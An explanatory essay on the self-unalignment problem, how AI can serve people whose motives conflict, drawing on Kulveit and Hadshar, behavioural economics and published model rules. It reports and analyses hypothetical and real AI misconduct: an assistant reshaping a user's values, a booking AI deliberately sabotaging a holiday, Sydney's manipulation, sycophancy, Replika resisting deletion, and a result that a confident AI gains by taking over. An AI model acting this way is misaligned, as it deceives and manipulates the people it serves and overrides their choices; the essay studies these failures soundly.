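# The self-unalignment problem: aligning AI with people whose own motives conflict

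## What the problem is, and how to describe a divided person

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, and the self-unalignment problem is how to do this when a person's own wants conflict. Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant on Sunday to block her streaming apps after eleven on work nights, even if she pleads with it. On Tuesday at twenty past eleven, she asks it to lift the block for one more episode. She is sincere both times. The assistant cannot honour both requests, and telling it to "do what she wants" doesn't settle which request it should follow.

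Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar published *The self-unalignment problem* in April 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where researchers discuss AI alignment. The essay starts from a picture that most alignment research shares, in which an AI, A, should stand in some relation to a system, H, such that A does what H wants. H may be one human or a group. Alignment therefore depends on both H and A. Somebody also has to define the relation, and a designer who never writes a definition down still builds one into the AI. One proposal has the AI infer a person's goals from their behaviour, and another has it keep learning their preferences in cooperation with them.

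### Is a person aligned with themselves?

A relation is reflexive if everything has that relation to itself, as with "is the same height as" but not "is a parent of". Kulveit and Hadshar ask whether alignment is reflexive, that is, whether H would count as aligned with H under a given proposal's definition. They answer that for most existing definitions this is either unclear or plainly false. Under one definition, for example, A is aligned with H if A carries out H's stated plans. The woman with the streaming block does not carry out her own stated plans, so by that standard she is not aligned with herself, or "self-unaligned".

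The definition can still be useful, since an AI could carry out plans that H would neglect, as a good secretary does for a boss. But designers can no longer just tell the AI to copy what H does, because H's behavior doesn't meet the standard they have set for the AI.

Kulveit and Hadshar argue that alignment researchers treat the conflicts within H as a detail, and expect a method that works for a coherent H to extend to an incoherent one. They do not think researchers believe that people are coherent. They say there is sometimes a "shell game" in which everyone assumes that a properly aligned AI will know what to do about inner conflict. They also reject leaving the problem to future, more capable systems, because the AIs already in use have to deal with divided people.

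Kulveit argued that the problem doesn't depend on any notion of human values, in reply to a commenter who suggested that an AI should give up guessing at them, do what it is told and avoid damage. Those two instructions can conflict, because almost any act carries some risk, so "do no damage", read strictly, can mean "do nothing". A strong learner will also work out what led the person to give an instruction. And telling an AI to "do what I said" already involves choosing which product of a divided mind it should obey.

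### A toy model and three readings of "what H wants"

To make the question concrete, Kulveit and Hadshar sketch an H with a simple structure:

- a set of parts, p1 to pn, with different goals, motivations or preferences;
- one model of the world, which all the parts share;
- an aggregation mechanism, Σ, which turns what the parts want into actions in the light of that world model.

For the woman with the streaming block, p1 wants to finish the series and p2 wants to be fit for work on Wednesday. The parts agree about the facts, such as how long the episode is and when the alarm will go off. Σ is whatever process in her turns the two motives into an action, in this case a tap on the screen.

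"What H wants" could then mean the output of Σ, which on Tuesday night is the request to lift the block. It could also mean what the individual parts want, the episode and the sleep, without deciding how to trade one for the other. Or it could mean the output of a Pareto-optimal aggregation of those wants.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one part better off and none worse off. If uᵢ(a) measures how well action a serves part pᵢ, then action b is a Pareto improvement on action a when uᵢ(b) ≥ uᵢ(a) for every part and uᵢ(b) > uᵢ(a) for at least one. An aggregation is Pareto-optimal if no available action is ever a Pareto improvement on the one it picks.

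Suppose the woman scrolls through trailers in bed for an hour, neither watching nor sleeping, and that this scores (0, 0) for p1 and p2. Watching the episode scores (3, 0) and turning out the light scores (0, 3). Both are Pareto improvements on scrolling, but neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, because switching between them lowers one part's score by three points. A Pareto-optimal aggregation would therefore rule out scrolling, but Pareto optimality doesn't determine whether she watches the episode or turns out the light, which is what she and her assistant were arguing about.

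The readings also differ on reflexivity, or whether H does what H wants. If what H wants is the output of Σ, then she does what she wants at any given moment by definition, and a conflict appears only over time, when Tuesday's output undoes Sunday's. If it is what the parts want, she falls short whenever serving one part frustrates another. On the Pareto reading, she does what she wants as long as she avoids choices, such as spending an evening on trailers, that could be improved for one part without making another worse off. The claim that people are self-unaligned is therefore weakest under a definition that looks only at what someone does right now, and that definition creates its own problems once an AI starts to act on it.

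### Where the parts come from

The idea that a mind has parts is much older than the essay. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind* that minds consist of many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. Economists reached a similar idea by thinking about bad habits. Schelling (1980) wrote that people sometimes behave "as if they had two selves", one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco. He also collected the tricks people use on themselves. Some set their watches ahead. One corporate dining room took lunch orders at 9:30, soon after breakfast, when people were least tempted by food, and at noon served only what they had ordered.

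Thaler and Shefrin (1977), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, modelled a person as an organization, using the economics of bosses and employees whose interests differ. Their model has a far-sighted "planner" and a "doer" that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) calls myopic in its background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize. Shefrin (2025) describes their 1981 version as the first formal economic model of a decision-maker with two systems.

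The psychiatrist George Ainslie instead divides the person by time. A woman who sees tonight's choice as a test for later nights has an extra reason to hold out for the larger, later reward. Ainslie compares her position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do badly if cheating becomes a habit. The other players are her own expected future states of mind. The lines she draws between cooperating and cheating become "personal rules", such as no television on work nights.

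The best-known treatment on LessWrong is Kaj Sotala's *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* (2019), which draws on neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation. Sotala calls the picture of a person as a single agent, with beliefs, goals and actions that follow from them, a leaky abstraction, meaning one that works until the details underneath start to show. Sotala explains akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, as a disagreement among subagents, which are parts of the mind with their own beliefs and goals. On this account, a new behaviour wins out only if the mind as a whole thinks it is probably better and no heavily weighted subagent expects it to turn out badly. Sotala's subagents can therefore disagree about what will happen, whereas the parts in Kulveit and Hadshar's simpler toy model cannot, because they share a world model.

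Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kulveit for *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, said he wasn't sure he accepted the model of human psychology as interacting subagents. Kulveit's standard for calling something an agent is fairly undemanding. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he counts a thing as an agent if describing it by its aims is short and efficient, as "the cat is chasing the mouse" is compared with a physical description of the cat. By that test, a craving for cake might count as an agent only on some days.

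Filan could be right without weakening Kulveit and Hadshar's case, because they say that the parts are only sometimes usefully represented as agents. Their case requires only that a person's motives conflict. Kanwal and Tran (2026), reviewing research on preferences in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that economists can describe such conflict without treating the parts as agents. Some formal models split a person into short-term and long-term selves, but others keep a single set of preferences and let the person care about which options are available, so that she can prefer to have no cake in the house.

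### How much conflict, and how deep

A person can want several things without being in conflict. Someone who likes both tea and long walks can rank every mixture of the two, and a designer can write that ranking as one function for an AI to maximise. Schelling made this distinction in one of the Tanner Lectures, using the example of a person who is a warrior by day and a romantic by night. The person alternates between the two moods and in neither mood rejects the other as illegitimate. The self-unalignment problem arises only when one motive counts against acting on another, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

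Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, a handheld device that beeped seven times a day for a week. At each beep, participants reported any desire they felt then or had felt in the past half hour. They rated its strength and how much it conflicted with their other goals, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires, mostly for things like food, sleep and drink. They rated 47% of these as conflicting at least mildly with another goal, and about 20% as conflicting quite a lot or highly. They acted on 70% of the desires they didn't try to resist and 17% of those they did.

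The participants' average age was 25, and 73% were students. The study also didn't randomly assign people to resist their desires, so the drop from 70% to 17% isn't a clean measure of willpower's effect. I would not rely on the exact share of conflicted desires, but these numbers make it hard to see inner conflict as a rare defect.

The results on circumstances matter more for the toy model. Among participants who were very drunk, resisting lowered the rate of giving in only from 66% to 55%. Participants acted on fewer of their desires when other people were present, and resisted less when those people were already indulging. Hofmann and colleagues found no link between other people's presence and how strong or conflicted a desire was, so the difference arose later, between motive and action. An AI that treats people's choices as a statement of what they want will also pick up the effects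 of alcohol and company.

Temptation may also account for a minority of self-control conflicts. In *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, another study that questioned people during their daily lives, participants described a self-control conflict in 33.9% of 41,461 reports. They struggled to start something in 17.6% of all reports and to keep going in 9.2%, most often with studying. They struggled to hold back from something in 7.1%.

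Self-reports can't show whether people care enough about these conflicts to do anything about them. Locking away one's own money is better evidence, because a person with one stable ranking of options gains nothing by removing an option she could decline. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that barred withdrawals until the client reached a date or savings goal she had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, but 202 people (28.4%) opened it.

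In the survey, clients had chosen between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. Some took the 200 pesos in the first case and the 300 in the second. Women who reversed in this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, a result significant only at the 10% level. For men, the effect was small and not significant. After a year, average balances in the group assigned to the offer had risen by 81 percentage points relative to a control group, again significant at the 10% level.

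A third group got the same home visit and encouragement to save, but wasn't offered the account. The average difference in balances between this group and the clients offered the account was not statistically significant, although those offered it were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all. The take-up is therefore stronger evidence that some clients wanted to be bound than the balances are that binding them increased their savings.

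Some women may instead have opened the account to keep their savings from a husband or relatives. Ashraf and colleagues noted that single women were, if anything, more likely to open it, but many single women there live with extended family. In *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, they report that married women with little bargaining power who were offered the account spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. If a woman opened the account to protect her savings from her family, the conflict was between members of the household. An AI serving that household would still face a self-unaligned H, but her choice to lock up the savings would be poor evidence that she was divided herself.

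### Sydney and the reporter

A company can also be self-unaligned. Kulveit and Hadshar's essay closes with an example that involves both a divided person and a divided company. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, had a long conversation with a New York Times reporter. It described fantasies of hacking and spreading misinformation, said it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Most people took this as a plain case of misalignment.

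Sydney seems misaligned if we consider only the reporter's most obvious motive, which was presumably to stay married. But he talked to the chatbot for a long time, and Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that he wanted a shocking, memorable story, which a sufficiently perceptive reader could tell from his questions. By that standard Sydney did rather well, since he published a great story and also stayed married. One commenter went further and called the chatbot "completely aligned" with a self-unaligned reporter, because the reporter had brought up Jung's idea of a hidden "shadow" side and asked it to play along.

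This reading depends on a guess about one man's motives, made after the story had succeeded. It is also hard to apply to other users. Kulveit mentions in the interview with Filan that Sydney threatened and gaslit people, most of whom were presumably not trying to get a front-page story.

Microsoft's wants are no easier to pin down. For simplicity, Kulveit and Hadshar suppose that the company told the chatbot to do nothing illegal, racist or offensive, to help the user, and to be interesting and engaging. A declaration of love is engaging and, though creepy, arguably inoffensive. "Help the user" could mean that Microsoft has in effect rented the chatbot out, so that it should serve the user even against Microsoft's wishes. More likely, the company wanted it to respond to users as Microsoft would want. But part of Microsoft probably wanted the attention, another part feared bad press, and a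 third cared about the share price.

Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that if designers have no explicit idea of how an AI deals with a self-unaligned person or company, the result can be "pretty much anything", and people will be able to justify it afterwards with some definition of alignment. They say they are not arguing that Sydney was smart and aligned.

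## Choosing what in the person the AI should serve

Unless a designer decides what in the person the AI should serve, the outcome could be "pretty much anything". In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar sort the targets implicit in existing alignment proposals into three kinds, which are the person's output (choices, requests or approval), the person's separate parts, and a learned model of the whole person. They think aligning an AI with any of the three goes wrong.

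### The person's output

An AI with this target acts on the output of Σ, the process that turns a person's motives into action. It lifts the streaming block on Tuesday because the woman asks it to. Designers can observe requests and choices directly, without a theory of what goes on inside her. She stays in charge in an obvious sense, because she can ask for something else.

Kulveit and Hadshar object that processes like Σ lose information. A vote represents the voters' preferences imperfectly, and an AI that looks only at the result will keep neglecting whichever parts tend to be outvoted. They also doubt that the arrangement is stable, because an AI that learns to predict a person's requests well will model the parts behind them, and it can then win more approval by changing the person.

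In their example, a user asks an AI assistant for help to be more productive at work. The user also pays attention to friends, family, sports and art. If the user stopped caring about these, they would give work more attention, at least for a while. A smart assistant may understand that the user doesn't "really want" this, but its goal is to fulfill the request, so it tries to make the user stop caring about them anyway.

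Approval ratings would be a poor way to catch this failure, because the user would be working more and, no longer missing their friends, would have nothing to complain about. Somebody would have to check something the assistant has no incentive to improve, such as how often the user still calls those friends, or compare the user's present satisfaction with what they cared about before.

### The separate parts

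An AI can instead learn what each part of the person wants and combine these wishes better than the person does. It might replace the person's rough way of deciding with a more capable one, as a committee might replace a show of hands with proper bargaining. It might also look for every Pareto improvement, such as getting the woman to stop scrolling through trailers and either watch something or go to sleep.

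People have their own ways of deciding between conflicting motives, and an AI that acts on what it predicts they would want can set those aside. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine a user who asks an AI for a nice destination for a holiday with their partner. The AI simulates years of the user's inner dialogue and concludes that only a fear of living alone keeps the couple together. It predicts that the user would want to break up after longer reflection, so it books somewhere horrible to cause a fight.

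This kind of failure can be hard to spot, even though the user asks for one thing and gets another. In the holiday case, the user sees only a bad hotel and would have to read the AI's reasoning to learn that it chose the hotel on purpose. I think most people would object even if the AI were right about the relationship, which suggests that accuracy isn't the main issue. One commenter on the essay argued that thinking and arguing about values is part of what people value, so an AI should leave such decisions to people for that reason, and not only because doing so leads to better decisions.

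### A learned model of the whole person

The third option is to train a large model to represent all the person's parts, how they combine, and what the person believes about the world. Nobody then has to decide in advance how a person divides into parts or which motives count. Kulveit and Hadshar say that something similar happens in large language models, and that this is roughly what designers get by default if they ignore the problem.

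A representation of the person doesn't yet determine what the AI should do. Kulveit and Hadshar assume that the usual next step is to give everything in the representation more computing power, so that the parts, the beliefs and the bargaining all become more sophisticated. But some values are harder to compute than others. A wish to finish a series is simple to represent and satisfy, while a wish to be a good daughter involves other people's feelings and years of family history. If the simple wish grows faster, the balance between the two shifts without anyone having chosen it, and nobody knows whether the parts should grow in proportion anyway. The result could resemble either of the other targets or something else.

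This failure would probably show up as drift between versions of an AI. A tester could give successive versions the same request and the same records of one person, and see whether the weight given to family falls as the model gets stronger. A change wouldn't prove that the newer version was wrong, since it might be more accurate about what the person wants. To judge that, the tester would need independent evidence of what the person wants, and the obvious source is the person's behaviour.

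### Why behaviour doesn't settle the matter

Suppose a man vows on Monday to give up cake, then eats a slice at an office party on Friday. An AI trying to help him has to infer both what he values and how well he acts on his values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that his behavior alone can't determine both.

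They describe what he values with a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation. A planner p, which contains all his rationality and biases, turns R into a policy π, a list of what he does in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits the man if p(R) = π. For the cake eater, π is "vow on Monday, eat on Friday", and at least four pairs fit.

| Reading | What he values (R) | How he plans (p) | What a helpful AI would do |
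|---|---|---|---|
| He slipped | 1 for vowing, 1 for declining cake, 0 for anything else | Picks the higher score, but picks the lower one when cake is within reach | Keep cake away from him |
| He got what he wanted | 1 for vowing (it pleases his doctor), 1 for eating cake, 0 for anything else | Picks the higher score | Pass him a slice |
| He doesn't care | 0 for everything | Vows and eats whatever the scores are | Nothing in particular |
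| He wants the reverse of the man who slipped | −1 for vowing, −1 for declining cake, 0 for anything else | Flips every sign, then plans like the man who slipped | Talk him out of vowing and pass him a slice |

The general proof is that any reward function fits π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Watching the man for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the AI knows exactly what he would do in every situation.

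When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that this doesn't single out the sensible reading. The second and third rows are about as short as any fitting pair can be, because a program can build them directly from the list of what he does. The fourth row is the first with a few minus signs added, so the two are about equally simple, although they imply opposite ways of treating him. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible reading of a real person is longer than the silly ones, since it has to specify how strongly each bias acts and when.

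People still judge each other's wants and lapses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. One such assumption would be that a man's calm vow is better evidence of what he wants than the slice he grabs at a party. A designer can build that in, which selects the first row, but the designer will have chosen the AI's target rather than discovered it. Asking the man is sensible, but his answer is more behaviour to interpret, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

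Looking inside a person's head might help us work out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better hand. If we could read the algorithm she follows, we could see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's confidence. We would still have to know what each of her internal variables stood for, and working that out in a human brain is itself a hard problem.

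Settling on the first row also carries a risk. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if an AI is confident about someone's reward function and sees that the person pursues it badly, it scores better by taking over. The holiday-booking AI reasons in much the same way.

### Is there a consistent chooser to find?

In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, the man has one true reward function, even if nobody can identify it. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question that assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticise the habit in behavioural economics of treating a person as a rational chooser inside a faulty psychological shell. On that view, an adviser strips away the errors and serves the preferences that remain.

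They reply that psychology gives no reason to expect consistent preferences beneath people's inconsistent choices. Someone with full information, perfect self-control and unlimited reasoning ability could still want cake when the cafeteria displays it at the front and fruit when it doesn't, without being mistaken in either case. The display changes what the person feels like eating, and reasoning can't determine which feeling is correct.

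If the man at the party thinks the cake is sugar-free, telling him otherwise corrects an error, and he can decide again. The objection applies when he knows all the relevant facts on both Monday and Friday and still wants different things. An AI meant to serve what he "really" wants may then have nothing definite to look for, and it will fill the gap with its designers' assumptions. This worries me more than the proof about behaviour, because a brain scan could in principle help find a hidden preference but not one that doesn't exist.

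### Experiments in which the targets come apart

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with ones based on their ideal preferences. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles, and trained models to predict both ratings. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts. Each was then recommended one of ten unseen articles: the one the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal picks differed. Actual picks tended to be about a paternity scandal, and ideal picks about personal finance tips.

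| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, whatever they chose, so the later ratings don't just reflect who chose to read it. But each person read only one article, and every outcome except the choice to read was self-reported. The comparison was also uneven. When Khambatta and colleagues checked their models on the first group, the ideal picks scored about 15 points out of 100 higher than the actual picks on ideal preference, while the actual picks scored only about 4 points higher on actual preference. A platform with years of data on its users could probably find much more tempting articles,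 which might widen the gap in clicks and enjoyment.

The title says that ideal preferences make users "better off", but that depends on which part of the person is judging. The part that wanted the scandal enjoyed the scandal more. The experiment does show that an AI can learn the two targets separately, and that a company that measures only clicks will miss a difference its users notice.

Users may not notice when an AI flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They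 also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with political opinions. The 3,285 participants in their three experiments preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots left participants with more extreme views and more certain of them, and they saw those chatbots as unbiased.

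Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants were presumably in the right and had no reason to apologise, so the results don't show that flattery served each of them worse. They do show why asking people afterwards isn't a reliable check. Khambatta and colleagues' readers enjoyed the scandal and then reported that it hadn't done them much good, but people who had been flattered rated the flatterer more highly.

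Choosing what to serve in a person is harder for AI companions, because the user may be attached to the system they are judging. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes three dilemmas within one person. The first is whether a companion should give its user what they want now or challenge them for the sake of their later self, for instance by declining a task so that they keep the skill. The second is how someone can make up their own mind when the adviser also shapes what they want. The third is how to weigh the comfort of a companion against ties with other people. A companion may ease loneliness, but if it never disagrees with the user, it is poor practice for handling disagreement with friends.

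Kirk and colleagues call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to get short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. They note that Replika, a companion chatbot, has tried to talk users out of deleting the app. If an AI's goal is to serve users' choices, a user who stays after such a plea counts as a success.

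### Why not just do as told?

One commenter wanted AI to "do what I said" and avoid damage, which is an attractive position. The commenter argued that harm is much simpler to define than human values, since death, injury and the destruction of civilisation are easier to describe than a good life. People could write the list of harms themselves, drawing on existing laws.

Another commenter doubted that the list would stay simple, asking whether uploading a mind to a computer counts as death and whether surgery to lengthen someone's legs counts as an injury. People already disagree about cosmetic surgery, and an AI with a list of harms would have to take sides.

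In the comment thread of *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit answered that "do what I said" is roughly the first target again, and that the AI would still have to model the person, because understanding most non-trivial requests takes a fairly complex model of what the words mean. One reply in the thread was that a home robot trained on a very large dataset would know good outcomes from bad ones in almost every situation. That may be true of most errands, but it requires the robot to know what people want, which the proposal was meant to avoid. It also might not help the assistant choose between the two things it was told by the woman with the streaming block, since neither would do anyone much harm.

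### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The companies that build the leading models have had to answer this question in practice. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that the company wants models to follow instructions within set limits rather than their own view of what is good, because otherwise OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everybody. The October 2026 version of the Spec, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, adds that models should understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation.

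Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Model Spec passage that deals most directly with divided users. The passage rejects a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which is the crudest version of serving the person's output, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", as the holiday-booking AI does. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If someone is about to send an angry email that they may regret, the model can say so, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

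Here the AI still serves the person's output, but the output they give after being offered a chance to reflect. It uses a learned model of the person only as evidence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection of the Model Spec explains how past conversations and memories should inform the AI's understanding of what users intend and prefer.

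Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should attend to a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them and the user's long-term well-being, while respecting the user's right to make decisions within their own life. Claude should therefore interpret a request in light of its purpose, and look beyond the request to the user's long-term interests. The constitution warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, and says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about us is.

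The constitution accepts a person's dependence on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and that reliance is fine, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. Under this test, Claude serves the person's considered judgment, which it has to predict. The constitution limits that prediction by telling Claude not to assume too much about what users "really" want, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore closer than their wording suggests, although Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as emphasizing character.

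Published rules are also only aims, which models may not fully meet. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

The streaming block is a difficult case. At twenty past eleven on Tuesday, an assistant that followed OpenAI's passage could remind the woman of what she said on Sunday and give her a moment to think. If she still wants the episode, the warning about predictions doesn't help the assistant choose, because Sunday's instruction was a real decision, made with this moment in mind. Anthropic's test of reflection seems to favour Sunday's instruction, while its respect for her right to decide could support either choice.

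## Combining motives that conflict

An assistant that knows what each of a person's motives favors still needs a rule for combining them to choose one action. Suppose a woman can work all evening, go to a family dinner, or work until seven and join the dinner late. The options score differently on her career motive than on her family motive.

| | Work | Split evening | Family dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
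| Career motive | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Family motive | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Sum | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Sum, with career scores doubled | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Product | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Product, with career scores doubled | 0 | 72 | 0 |

None of the options is a Pareto improvement on another, so Pareto optimality leaves all three open.

### Adding scores or multiplying them

The simplest rule is to add the two motives' scores, which selects the split evening. If all the career motive's scores are doubled, the rule selects work instead. But the doubled scores describe the same motive, because they rank the options, and gambles among them, in the same order. Adding the scores therefore requires an exchange rate between career and family, which neither motive's scores provide.

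Economists often use a theorem by John Harsanyi to defend adding utilities together. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) restate it for an AI that serves several people. If those people share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, which are the exchange rate between the utilities.

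The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that doesn't need a common scale. It multiplies the parties' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree, and picks the option with the largest product. With a fallback of zero for both motives, the split evening has a product of 36, against zero for any alternative. Doubling the career scores doubles every product, so the winner stays the same.

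This is a drawback when one motive matters more than the other. If dinner is a passing whim and the career is her life's ambition, Nash's rule treats them as it would two lifelong ambitions. The rule's result also depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose she stays at her desk out of habit whenever her motives deadlock. The fallback then scores 10 for the career motive and 0 for the family motive. The split evening would lower the career motive's score by four points, and no bargain beats staying at work. A company has a real fallback because it can walk away from a deal, but a motive can't leave the person who has it, so a designer would have to decide what its fallback means.

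### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Motives may also come with different beliefs, as Sotala's subagents do. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks how an AI should act for two players who disagree about the facts as well as about goals. He proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it always picks the action that maximises

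w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂]

P₁(o) is the probability that the first player's beliefs assigned to everything the AI has observed so far, given the AI's past actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility the first player would expect from the action. The AI uses each player's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that player, and shifts weight toward the player whose beliefs better predicted its observations.

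The reason is that people who disagree can gain from a bet. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice, who is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob, who is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing. Critch and Russell prove that a robot with fixed weights can't give both of them an expected 27.

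Suppose the woman's two motives start with equal weights, which are then updated on ten events. Each event has a probability of 0.8 under the career motive and 0.6 under the family motive. Since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.107 and 0.6¹⁰ about 0.006, the career motive ends up with 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.006), or about 95% of the weight. With the original scores for the evening, work now gets 9.5, the split evening 6 and dinner 0.5. Work beats the split evening once the career motive holds more than 60% of the weight, which takes only two events.

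In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar call the theorem a partial solution but "somewhat cruel", because a part's values could get lost if its model of the world was worse than other parts'. They add that a part with limited computing power must divide it between working out what it values and predicting events. Parts with simple values then have more left for prediction, and so gain influence.

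Critch would defend this by saying that both players agree to the arrangement in advance, each expecting to come out ahead. He assumes that they know each other's beliefs and disagree anyway. That may suit two countries building an AI together, one of his examples. But there is no such agreement among a woman's motives, and if the forecasts tied to her family motive are bad, that doesn't show that her family matters less.

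The objection doesn't apply to Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model, where all the parts share one model of the world. The parts therefore agree on the probability of every event, so the weights never change. Critch's formula then reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum, which still lacks an exchange rate between the parts' utilities.

### Voting and markets

Social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways of combining preferences, has long dealt with conflicting preferences. Kulveit and Hadshar consider it clearly relevant but doubt that it contains a full solution. The work they know of usually assumes that everyone shares a model of the world. They also think it doesn't adequately cover voters with limited reasoning ability or preferences that change.

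In his interview with Filan, Kulveit adds that social choice theory covers influence in only one direction, from a group's members to the group. It describes how employees' preferences might combine into a company's decision, but has no easy way to express a company's wish for more loyal employees. People have similar wishes about their own motives, as when someone wishes they wanted cigarettes less.

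Markets do have influence in both directions, because traders set prices and prices change what traders do. A designer could let a person's motives bid for control of that person's actions. Kulveit and Hadshar expect the natural currency to be computing power, which would again favour values that are easy to compute or push complex ones to become simpler. Traders can also collude, so markets need rules and regulators.

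Filan points out that one model of a mind as an auction gives every bidder an allowance, so a bidder who has been unlucky a million times can still try again. That would keep a weak motive from disappearing. But somebody has to set the allowances, and a motive with twice the allowance can bid twice as much, so somebody still has to decide how much weight each motive gets. Kulveit's main complaint is that buying and selling is too narrow a model of how the parts of a mind interact. Even a few private deals outside the market would change the result, and he would also like a model that can describe people who sabotage themselves.

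A more powerful AI could skip both and simulate a long negotiation between smarter versions of the motives. Kulveit and Hadshar say this may only rename the hard part of the problem. Kulveit suggests using board games to study whether the smarter versions would strike the same balance as the originals. Researchers would take a position that is even between two players of a given strength, make both players stronger, and see whether the position is still even.

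### A theory of agents made of agents

Kulveit thinks these rules fall short because a piece of mathematics is missing. In Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a lightly edited conversation with the AI model Claude, he compares the situation to the time before game theory, when people had informal ideas about conflict and cooperation in war, gambling and ethics but no common formal language for them. He wants a similar theory of hierarchical agency, in which both a whole and its members are usefully described as agents. It should meet three requirements:

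- The whole and its parts are the same type of mathematical object, so that the theory applies equally to a motive, a person and a company.
- It can describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at its parts' expense.
- Its objects represent intentions, meaning things like goals and beliefs.

Voting fails the first requirement because it combines agents into something that isn't an agent, which Kulveit calls a "contract". Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's formalism for dividing the world into an agent and its environment, have trouble with the third because their objects suit actions better than beliefs or goals. In the interview, Kulveit says they can't express that a cult wants its members to be more cultish.

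He also uses cults to explain the second requirement. Members seem to lose some of their agency to the group, but they approve of their actions, and their utility functions now match what the group wants. Under a theory based only on whether people get what they want, nothing would be wrong with this.

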